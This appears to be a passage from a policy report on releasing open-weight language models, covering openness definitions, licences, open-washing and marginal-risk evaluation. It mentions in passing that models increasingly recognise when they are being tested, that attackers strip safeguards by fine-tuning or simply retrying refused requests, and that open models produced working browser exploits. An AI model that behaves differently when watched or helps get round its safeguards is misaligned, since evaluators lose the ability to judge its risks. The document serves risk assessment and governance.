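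*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used those nine months. OpenAI partnered with four research groups, giving them the larger models under legal agreements or letting them generate text through a secure interface. A group at Cornell University showed people news stories that GPT-2 had continued from a real *New York Times* article. People found hand-picked stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the two largest versions, the figure was about 75%, statistically similar to that for the real articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that its output quickly came to reflect the ideology.

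OpenAI also built a detector that recognised text from the full model with about 95% accuracy, in a test where half the samples were machine-written. Where machine-written text is rarer, a larger share of the posts it flags would be human-written. If 10 posts in 1,000 came from GPT-2 and the detector misclassified 5% of both human and machine text, it would flag about 59 posts, of which only 9 or 10 would be machine-written.

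OpenAI monitored forums known for disinformation and hate. It saw some people discussing misuse, but they had little technical skill and talked about it less by May. It found no large-scale misuse, though it admitted that it couldn't observe well-resourced groups such as government-backed ones. Students at Brown University had published a similar model, and a student in Munich had replicated GPT-2 but decided not to release it. OpenAI concluded that secrecy would no longer stop a motivated group.

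These results don't establish that the delay prevented any harm. Perhaps people used the time to prepare, or perhaps GPT-2 was never very dangerous. Hugh Zhang took the second view in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He argued that secrecy makes sense for destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, but that deceptive technologies lose much of their power once people know about them. Most people now realise, for example, that photographs can be edited. He accepted that a short delay could be sensible if OpenAI committed to a release date. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

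The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected more to how OpenAI had made its decision. OpenAI had let some journalists try the full model but refused it to academics, and had published a list of risks without rigorously assessing them. It called its approach an experiment in "responsible disclosure", which in computer security means hiding a flaw until the software's maker has fixed it. EFF replied that no software maker could fix fake news, and that in February OpenAI had set no date for releasing the model. These criticisms were fair, and OpenAI dealt with some of them by working with universities and publishing its findings.

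EFF also feared that other laboratories would copy OpenAI and stop publishing. Solaiman's timeline of releases from 2018 to 2022 shows that developers restricted language models more often after GPT-2. But models were also becoming more valuable, so many companies might have restricted them anyway.

### Two standards for openness

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Under this definition, everyone must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. People can't do much studying with only a file of numbers, so the developer also has to supply:

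- the parameters, including the weights, on terms that OSI approves;
- the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered the data;
- "data information", meaning enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

In the data information, the developer must describe all the training data, including any they can't share, and explain where it came from, how they selected it and how people labelled it. They must also list the training data that is publicly available or available from third parties, even for a fee.

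According to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, volunteers tested the definition on existing models and five passed, among them OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI and Google's T5. Three others, including BLOOM, would probably pass if their developers changed the licence. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and Grok failed because they lacked required parts, had incompatible terms, or both.

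The other main standard comes from the Linux Foundation and its partners. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) separates openness, which depends on the licence, from completeness, which depends on how many parts the developer publishes. It lists 17 parts and sorts releases into three classes.

| Class | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | The model's architecture and final weights, a technical report, test results, and short documents ("cards") describing the model and the data |
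| II, Open Tooling | All of Class III, plus code for training, running and testing the model, the test data, and supporting software |
| I, Open Science | All of Class II, plus a research paper, the training data, the code that prepared it, and weights saved during training |

Each part of a release needs a suitable open licence, and one restrictive licence on an essential part disqualifies the whole release from counting as open. White and colleagues make an exception for raw training data, which a developer can publish under any licence or none. They recommend data licences for weights, because software licences such as MIT were written for code and may leave gaps.

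OSI's definition of open source doesn't match any of the three classes exactly. A Class III model doesn't meet it, because the developer can withhold the training code. The definition falls between Classes II and I, since it requires the code that prepared the data but not always the data itself.

### Is a description of the data enough?

That gap is the most disputed part of OSI's definition. Programmers can't call software open source if they keep the source code private, and many critics think the same rule should apply to training data. The European Open Source AI Index, which ranks models by openness, holds that open-source generative AI must include full access to the sources of its training data.

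OSI replies that people modify a trained model by fine-tuning its weights rather than editing its data, and that for this they need code more than the original data. It also argues that a stricter rule would exclude useful models. A hospital can't publish patients' records, but it can describe them in enough detail for another hospital to assemble similar ones. Copyright law sometimes lets a developer train on a text but not redistribute it. An article on All Things Open adds that requiring developers to publish their training data would permanently limit open-source developers to smaller datasets than their closed competitors use.

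These are good arguments about modifying a model, but they are less convincing about studying one. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, describe an earlier audit of C4, a large collection of web text. The auditors found that it contained test questions, which can inflate a model's scores, and that its filters had disproportionately removed text associated with minorities. They could find these problems because they had the data. A developer that hadn't noticed them would have left them out of its description.

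A description is also hard to check. Links to public data stop working, as OSI acknowledges, and the definition contains no test for whether a second system is "substantially equivalent". Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* supports the definition but says someone will eventually have to check individual systems as well as licences. OSI has said it will review only legal documents. So in practice the developer decides which data it can't share and whether its description is good enough.

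OSI's explanation of its definition is slightly stricter than the definition. The explanation requires developers to share any data they are legally free to share, whereas the definition only requires them to list public data and say where to get it. Adding the stricter rule to the definition would satisfy some of the critics without excluding the hospital.

### Four kinds of licence

MIT and Apache 2.0 are short, permissive licences originally written for software. People can use the work for anything if they keep the copyright notice and the text of the licence. Apache 2.0 also gives them permission to use the contributors' patents.

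Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) include a list of banned uses. According to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*, researchers from Microsoft, Google and IBM created them shortly before the argument over GPT-2 began. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) argued that organisations had published many ethical guidelines and that a licence could make such conditions legally enforceable.

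Meta's Llama licence bans certain uses and sets commercial terms. The licence for Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI, has commercial terms but no list of banned uses. Kimi K3 has also become part of a wider dispute about competition.

| | MIT or Apache 2.0 | BLOOM's RAIL licence | Llama 4 licence | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs permission | Nobody | Nobody | Companies that had over 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model; people and companies based in the EU get no rights to the model itself | Companies that sell access to AI models, if they and their affiliates took in over $20 million in any 12 months |
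| Banned uses | None | A list that includes giving medical advice and harming children | A separate policy that bans military use, among other things | None, except that users must obey the law |
| Credit | Keep the notice and licence text; Apache users also mark the files they change | Much the same as Apache | Display "Built with Llama", and start the names of derived models with "Llama" | Display "Kimi K3" in products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
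| Passing it on | Keep the original notice | Impose the same bans on the next user | Include Meta's licence | Include Moonshot's notice and terms |
| Meets OSI's definition | Yes | No | No | No |

Moonshot's terms have become stricter. The previous model, Kimi K2, had a "modified MIT" licence whose only addition was the display rule (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). For K3, the company added the rule about selling access and dropped the name MIT. The $20 million threshold applies to all of a company's revenue, including revenue unrelated to Kimi, so Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls it "comically low" and says almost every cloud company is above it. A company of any size can still use K3 internally without an agreement.

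### Why bans on harmful uses cause trouble

OSI's first freedom is to use a system for any purpose without asking permission. The RAIL and Llama licences forbid some purposes, and the Llama and Kimi licences require some companies to ask permission. None of the three therefore qualifies as open source under OSI's definition, even if most people find the conditions harmless.

The rule has practical reasons behind it, though it can look doctrinaire because it also covers uses few people want to defend, such as harming children with a language model. Developers have to write bans before they know how people will use the model, and the bans then apply to every copy. BLOOM's licence prevents a clinic from using the model to advise patients, even if doctors have tested the system and check each answer. Anyone who combines several models also has to obey the bans in every licence. Supporters of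 open source would rather leave harmful uses to the law, which applies whatever the licence says. This argument is stronger where the law already covers the harm.

Some developers publish a model under Apache 2.0 and add a separate acceptable-use policy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains why this is unlikely to work. Apache 2.0 already grants broad rights and sets all the conditions for redistribution, so it does not allow for further bans and often overrides them.

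Even a properly written ban may be unenforceable. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) gives several reasons under American law. Copyright protects human authorship, and an algorithm produces the weights, so the developer probably doesn't hold copyright in them. A contract binds only those who have agreed to it, and a person who gets the files from someone else may have agreed to nothing. Copyright law may also override a contract that merely restricts copying. The paper recommends that legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid, and that developers rely more on technical protections. Technical protections don't help much with open weights, because users can remove the protections.

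Developers seem unsure whether to restrict how their models are used. Stable Diffusion went from a licence with restrictions to an open one and back again, while DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model and then released R1 under the MIT licence. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) notes that no court had yet tested clauses that restrict use.

The evidence from practice isn't encouraging either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people had used Llama models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms prohibited. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced models into the software built with them. In 35.5% of cases, the software's developers had replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones, and many of them may not have read the licence.

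Licence clauses on commercial use probably work better than bans on harmful uses. A cloud company that sells access to Kimi K3 has to advertise the service, and it has money that Moonshot could sue for. Even if its lawyers doubt that anyone can own the weights, they may prefer a contract to a court case. A criminal using the same model doesn't have these reasons to comply. So a licence is most effective against established businesses, but its bans on harmful uses are usually aimed at other people.

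### BigScience, OLMo and Apertus

BigScience, which built BLOOM, tried to combine openness with restrictions on harmful use. Its volunteers formed over 30 working groups, on subjects from choosing the data to measuring the carbon footprint. Anyone with the interest and skills could join, but nobody selected the volunteers to resemble the people BLOOM would affect. They adopted an ethical charter whose values included openness and responsibility, which conflicted when they published BLOOM in 2022. They released the model with extensive documentation, but under a RAIL licence that applied some of the charter's concerns to users by restricting harmful uses.

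Experts still disagree about how open BLOOM is. Solaiman places it at the fully open end of the gradient. White and colleagues call it "source-available", their term for work that people can inspect but can't use freely. OSI wants a different licence. The disagreement is about whether a developer can restrict harmful uses and still call a model open.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, originally published Dolma, the training data for its OLMo model, under a licence that restricted its use. It then switched to an open data licence, which allowed it to release OLMo under Apache 2.0. For later versions, Ai2 has continued to publish the data, the code and weights from different points in training. Researchers can therefore check whether a sentence the model produced was in its training data, or study how an ability developed.

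Apertus, which the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich released with their national supercomputing centre in September 2025, also has an Apache licence and comes with its training code. Its developers used only publicly available data and published the scripts for preparing it. They left out text from websites that had asked for it not to be collected, even when they had copies from before the site objected. They acted responsibly by restricting their own choices, whereas BLOOM's developers did so by restricting users' choices.

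Publishing everything still doesn't prove that the published data produced the published weights. Two training runs with identical data and code can end with different weights because of small differences in how computers carry out calculations. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a language model trained with operations that give the same result every time. Volunteers can each repeat a small part of the training and check that it matches, so no single auditor has to pay for the whole run.

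The table below applies the two standards to four recent releases. OSI doesn't certify individual models, so the entries are judgements about how its rules apply.

| Release | What the developer published | Licence | OSI's definition | Model Openness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Weights and the code to run them | Moonshot's own | No, because some companies need permission | No class, for the same reason |
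| Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | Weights, with little about the data | Apache 2.0 | No, because the training code and full data information are missing | Class III at most |
| OLMo 3 (November 2025) | Final and earlier weights, code and data | Apache 2.0 | Probably yes | Probably Class I |
| Apertus (September 2025) | Final and earlier weights, code, and scripts for preparing the data | Apache 2.0 | Probably yes | Class I if the scripts count as publishing the data, otherwise Class II |

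Mistral Large 3 and Kimi K3 fail for different reasons. A cloud company can sell access to Mistral Large 3 without asking permission, but it learns little about how Mistral made the model.

### How often "open" is misleading

Critics accuse companies of "open-washing" when they market a system as open but withhold parts that people need to examine or reuse it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) says companies do this to influence policymakers and regulators as well as customers. The label can also bring legal advantages, since the EU exempts some open-source models from certain duties.

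Researchers can measure what developers withhold more easily than what they claim. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Models whose developers had disclosed training data that others could obtain made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022, but only 39% in 2025. By then, people were downloading more open-weight models without this information than truly open-source ones. This is a large decline in transparency among the models people download most, but some developers who withhold this information never said their models were open source. Moonshot, for example, consistently calls Kimi K3 "open weight".

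Islam and Zaman scored 41 releases on 24 questions about pre-training, such as where the data came from and how much computing power the developer used. ChatGPT made a first pass through the documents for each release, and both researchers then checked every score.

| | Releases | Average score out of 24 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 27 | 5.2 | 1 to 10 |
| Open-source or reproducible | 14 | 16.1 | 14 to 18 |

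Some of this gap follows from the definitions, because publishing code and data was one of the criteria for the second group. The scores within the first group are more revealing. Developers disclosed the size of the training data for 23 of the 27 open-weight releases, but adequately explained how they had acquired it for only five. None of the 27 included the training code. Across all 41 releases, no developer fully disclosed how much the training data overlapped with the tests used to judge the model.

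Developers also tend to disclose less over time. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases and found that the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Llama's score fell from 10 to 6, then rose to 8. Meta's report on the first Llama listed its data sources and each one's share of the data, but its later reports had no equivalent list. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over several releases. OLMo 3 matched OLMo 2's 17 points, though Ai2 improved on three questions and did worse on three others, including the one about how much computing power it used.

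Other kinds of AI have similar problems. *MusGO* (2025) assessed 16 models that generate music and found only one with fully open training data.

The European Open Source AI Index compares developers' claims of openness with what they release. In August 2025 it said that Proton, a Swiss privacy company, had set "a new record in open-washing" with its assistant Lumo. It traces open-washing to 2018, when Google marketed its language model BERT as open source. A more recent example is MiniMax M2.7. According to BestHub, its licence is labelled "MIT-style" but forbids commercial use without written permission, a restriction the MIT licence doesn't contain.

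A model can have the right licence label but lack the text of the licence. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) audited 4,077 models whose developers had labelled them with MIT, Apache or a similar licence. They found that 95.8% lacked the licence text, which these licences require people to pass on. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications on GitHub built with such models. This looks more like carelessness than deceit, because developers on Hugging Face can choose a licence label without uploading the licence itself. But it leaves a careful company unsure whether it has permission to use the model, a doubt the developer could remove by adding one short file.

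## Estimating the risk that publishing the weights adds

Licences do little to stop criminals, so if a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers, its developer has to address that risk before publishing the weights.

A company that offers a model as a service can correct its mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered through ChatGPT, and outsiders found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI published in August 2025, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but couldn't recall the copies people already had.

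The developer also cannot see what people do with their copies, and anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards. People often modify and republish an open model several times, which can make it hard to work out who is responsible when someone gets hurt.

### The marginal-risk framework

The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights is the risk the release would add to what closed models and other technologies already pose. It is a more useful guide to whether to publish than the possibility of misuse, because someone could misuse almost any capable model, just as they could misuse a search engine. By January 2025 experts broadly agreed that marginal risk was the right way to judge openness, according to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Marginal risk can be negative if a release makes some harm less likely.

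Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the procedure's six steps, and the table applies them to a made-up case in which a bank worries that a new open-weight model will help criminals write scam emails.

| Step | The bank's analysis |
|---|---|
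| Specify the threat | Criminals use the model to write emails that persuade customers to send them money |
| Analyse the risk without open models | Criminals already send a million emails a month, and one in 1,000 of those that arrive succeeds |
| Analyse the existing defences | Filters stop 98% of the emails, so 20,000 arrive and 20 customers lose money |
| Present evidence of the marginal risk | In a trial, emails written with the model succeed one time in 500. That would mean 40 victims, so the release adds 20 |
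| Analyse how hard it is to defend against the added risk | If the bank delayed payments to new recipients, it would stop half of all these scams, and the release would add only 10 victims |
| State the uncertainty and assumptions | The trial was small. If the true rate is one in 400, the release adds 30 victims without the delay |

Showing that a model can write a convincing scam is only part of estimating the risk that publishing its weights adds. The estimate also depends on how many people criminals were already deceiving and whether banks could easily respond.

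Kapoor and colleagues found gaps of this kind in much of the earlier research. For several types of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, the research was not enough to establish how much risk open models added. Studies had also covered different steps and made different assumptions, which explains some of the disagreement between experts. In some cases the framework helped explain why the added risk was low, but the lack of good evidence about biological weapons doesn't mean that the added risk there is also low.

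The estimate depends heavily on the baseline. In the example, the bank compared the new model with a world without open models and found that it added 20 victims. Suppose criminals can already download another model whose emails succeed one time in 625, which means 32 victims. Compared with that model, the new one adds 8 victims. Developers usually make the second comparison, which gives the lower number.

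The baseline is also hard to measure, as Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, and developers often don't make clear which attackers they have in mind. Zhang proposes that they describe the attacker before running any tests, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan. The description would cover technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and available time. This would stop a developer from testing the model against an amateur and then claiming it was safe in the hands of a well-funded group.

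Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian members of parliament in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise when someone is testing them, so a developer may miss a dangerous ability even with a well-designed test.

### OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss

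OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss is one of the most thorough that a developer has published. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version on 5 August 2025, under an Apache 2.0 licence and a usage policy (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI had postponed the release in July to do more safety testing.

Developers of open models had usually reported how often the model refused harmful requests. This is a poor guide to the risk, because a determined attacker will modify the model before using it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore asked in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how capable gpt-oss was compared with existing models, and how much more capability a skilled attacker could get out of it.

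They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then took the role of this attacker, producing a version of the larger model that hardly ever refused and training it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from a worrying level in that area. They did not publish the modified versions.

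In biology they used four tests of their own and four from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks.

| What they compared the modified model with | Reason for the comparison | Result in biology |
|---|---|---|
| A version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that does not refuse | It approximates what an attacker could get from a closed model by evading its safeguards | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the others; about equal on SecureBio's |
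| The open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking | People could already download them | Generally the best, often by a small margin; 3 to 5 points ahead of a version of R1 with web browsing on SecureBio's tests |
| Human experts, on some tests | It shows whether the model is close to expert level | Better on one set of written questions, but worse at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures |

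The modified model did worse than o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" in both cybersecurity and biology. For biology, the company defines High as giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance what open models could do. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss. They say the decision to publish was based partly on these results, and also on who the likely attackers were and what safeguards were available.

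The comparison with other open models probably overstates the added risk. The team gave gpt-oss extra training and a web browser but mostly tested the other models as they were, so those models' worst case could also be worse than their scores suggest. The comparison with o3 probably understates the added risk, because somebody who tries to misuse o3 has to get past OpenAI's monitoring and may lose their account, while somebody with the weights of gpt-oss faces neither obstacle. The tests also only approximated real misuse, since nobody measured whether novices achieved more with the model than without it.

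As a preventive measure, OpenAI had roughly halved the material from several biology datasets in the training data for gpt-oss. But the team found that the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call the approach sensible on its face but object that OpenAI based it on a "moving target" and used its own framework without external oversight. SecureBio ran tests but had no say in the release. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. The public therefore learned something about gpt-oss from OpenAI's work, but it set no standard that other developers had to meet.

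At least one other company has followed the method. Thinking Machines, an American company led by Mira Murati, published the weights of its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026 (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's own tests, a version trained to comply with harmful requests, and early access for four outside organisations. Among the four, FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The company also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising it, might make existing dangers more accessible. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

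### How far open models trail closed ones

Comparisons with closed models depend on how far behind the open ones are. Researchers usually measure this gap in months, by finding when a closed model first scored about the same as the best open model.

| Estimate | Subject | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
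| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. According to its *Open-weight models*, the average gap of 4 months in 2026 amounted to 8 points on this index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for technically minded beginners to problems for people with over ten years' experience. The best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.AI, matched closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost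 seven months before it. In similar tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

AISI also found that the models' safeguards barely hindered the researchers. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task but complied when they tried again. Open models were also cheaper. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of the closed models that AISI priced and $46 with GLM-5.2.

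Epoch AI's October figure is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two groups use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap is growing. The gap also varies by subject. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a test in which models looked for 717 known errors in mathematical papers. GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, found 77.4% of them, and the best open model, GLM-5.3, found 51.5%. Six open models together found fewer errors than GPT-6 Astra. But GLM-5.3 found 42 of the 47 serious errors, three fewer than GPT-6 Astra.

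The gap in months between open and closed models can also shrink while the difference in ability grows. If closed models improve by 2 points a month and open ones are six months behind, the difference is 12 points. If closed models speed up to 5 points a month and the gap falls to four months, the difference grows to 20 points. This matters because AISI saw some of its largest jumps ever in April 2026, from the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match those jumps as quickly.

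If the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, people who defend computer systems have about that long to prepare before anyone can download an ability that only closed models have today. Open models can already do serious damage. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

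A developer can reasonably argue that its open model adds little risk because closed models are months ahead, but only if attackers can use those closed models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of trusted organisations before making it available more widely. Most criminals could not use it during that time, so a developer should have left it out of the baseline. An equally capable open model released then would have added a lot of risk, even though it wouldn't have advanced the frontier.

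### How small additions accumulate

Most of these assessments estimate whether a release adds much to the risk that exists at the time. Bengio and colleagues object that each release can look acceptable while the total risk becomes much larger, and Tse and colleagues build this objection into their framework.

Suppose the risk of some kind of attack starts at 100, and each of eight releases raises it by 10% of its current level.

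| Number of releases | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of risk | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 146 | 161 | 177 | 195 | 214 |

If each release raises the risk by 10%, eight releases more than double it (1.1<sup>8</sup> ≈ 2.14). A rule that permits any increase of up to 10% would allow all eight, because each new model raises the baseline for the next. Every developer can also truthfully say that holding back its own model would make little difference.

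Imprecise tests make this worse. If a test can't reliably detect an increase of less than 15%, all eight developers could report finding no significant difference from existing models.

One release can also speed up the next. Axios reported that Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, in the last stage of training Inkling. Anyone making a comparison when Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 could not have counted that effect.

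The example may still exaggerate the problem, because it assumes that every release gives attackers something new. If eight models all help with the same task equally well, the last seven may add almost nothing. If defenders also cut the risk by 5% after each release, it would end at about 142 instead of 214. And if attackers could get the same help from closed models, some of the increase would have happened anyway.

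A simple remedy is to measure risk against a fixed date as well as against current models. If a government or a group of developers decided that the risk should never exceed 150, it would permit the first four releases in the example and block the fifth unless defences had improved. Tse and colleagues suggest a looser approach, in which developers periodically review whether the overall trend should change their threshold for release. Both approaches are difficult because nobody can measure the total risk of, say, biological attack precisely enough to know when it has risen by half. A limit on what models can do would be easier to check, but it's only a rough substitute for a limit on risk.

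### Proposals for tiered release

A developer can widen access to a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, and can stop before publishing the weights. Several groups have tried to work out which factors should determine how widely a model is released.

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, want shared standards because companies make very different decisions about similar models. In 2025, Anthropic flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general tests. Those tests don't measure how much a model helps with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but nobody outside the companies can tell without a common standard.

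Thinking Machines' proposal covers the company's own models. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published the most detailed of the three proposals, a framework for all developers of leading open-weight models. Its contributors come from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models.

| | Özcan and colleagues | Thinking Machines | Tse and colleagues |
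|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Government safety institutes should develop shared thresholds | No fixed threshold; choose "the most open option the evidence supports" | Lower than for closed models; green, yellow and red zones |
| Tests | Tests of specific threats, designed with experts in fields such as biosecurity | Internal tests, outside testers and a version trained to comply with harmful requests; also whether society's defences are ready | Worst-case tests and comparisons with existing tools; new tests after any material change to the model |
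| If the model is too risky to publish | Downloads for verified researchers, or access in a controlled environment without the weights | Access through an API, or fine-tuning on the company's machines | Yellow: staged or restricted release. Red: no release |
| Who signs off | The developer, following standards that outsiders set | Thinking Machines | Mainly the developer's own committees, with outside audits for the most capable models |

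Tse and colleagues have a good reason for wanting a lower threshold for open models. Suppose a closed model succeeds at some harmful task in 40% of attempts, but its safeguards and monitoring block nine attempts in ten. Attackers then succeed 4 times in every 100 attempts. With an equally capable open model that has no such protections, they would succeed 40 times. To be as safe as the closed model, the open model would have to succeed in no more than 4% of attempts. The real numbers are unknown, but a developer that uses the same threshold for both kinds of model is assuming that safeguards and monitoring achieve nothing.

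Under the framework, the threshold would depend on four things considered together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after hostile fine-tuning, and how well society can withstand the harm. The framework doesn't give numbers for combining these, so two companies could follow it carefully and put the same model in different zones. It recommends the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continued monitoring for a model that is more capable than the leading closed models, and only simple checks for one that is far behind them.

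They leave out the risk that people lose control of an AI system, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Thinking Machines had Inkling tested for such behaviour. Testing seems safer, since a developer can't withdraw an open model if the evidence changes.

Epoch AI's Firefox attacks used GLM-5.3, which Z.AI had already released in stages. In August 2026 Z.AI let selected security partners test the model, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The attacks show that a model can go through every stage of such a release and still have serious offensive abilities. They don't prove that Z.AI should have withheld the model, because the marginal risk depends on what attackers could do with other models.

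Özcan and colleagues compare restricted downloads to medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give data only to approved researchers who follow security rules. But restricted downloads can leak, as Meta's first LLaMA model did. Keeping the weights on the developer's machines is more secure. Thinking Machines says that hosted fine-tuning preserves most of the benefits of openness, though it has a commercial interest in that view because it sells such a service, called Tinker.

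Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not decided what evidence should move a model to the next stage, what should stop it, or how to measure whether society is ready. It plans to publish more detailed rules. Until it publishes them, outsiders can't tell whether the company has followed its own policy.

None of the three proposals gives an independent body the power to refuse a release. Tse and colleagues say a yellow-zone model needs authorisation, but not from whom. Özcan and colleagues propose that governments enforce safety standards, with developers applying them until then. Zhang notes that British and American government bodies have recognised restricting the release of weights as one of the strongest safeguards, yet there is still no clear procedure for deciding when to use it. Unless the law provides such a procedure, the company that wants to publish the model also decides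 whether the tests are good enough.

### How many developers run such tests

Few developers evaluate their open models in ways suited to open weights. The best count comes from *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND. The paper proposes four evaluation approaches that account for the particular risks of open weights, and reviews 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Developers used all four approaches for only one family, and used none of them for most families.

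Some of these developers may have run tests without publishing them, and a small model far behind the frontier may not need all four. But if a developer keeps its tests private, nobody else can check its conclusion or use its results as a baseline. Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools, two years after Kapoor and colleagues explained why they should.

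A company that has a safety framework may not show how it applied the framework. When Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, it published no assessment of the model against its own framework, according to Özcan and colleagues. Mistral had published rules for moderating what users type, but no tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss was unusually careful, but according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), which compares eight developers, OpenAI released the weights with no tamper-resistant safeguards.

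## Weighing access, competition and concentrated power against that risk

To decide whether to publish a model's weights, a developer needs to know both the risk of releasing them and what people would lose if it withheld them. Supporters claim that open weights allow independent research, lower prices, give users control over their own data, help defenders and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. The evidence is much stronger for some of these benefits than for others.

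### Research, prices and control

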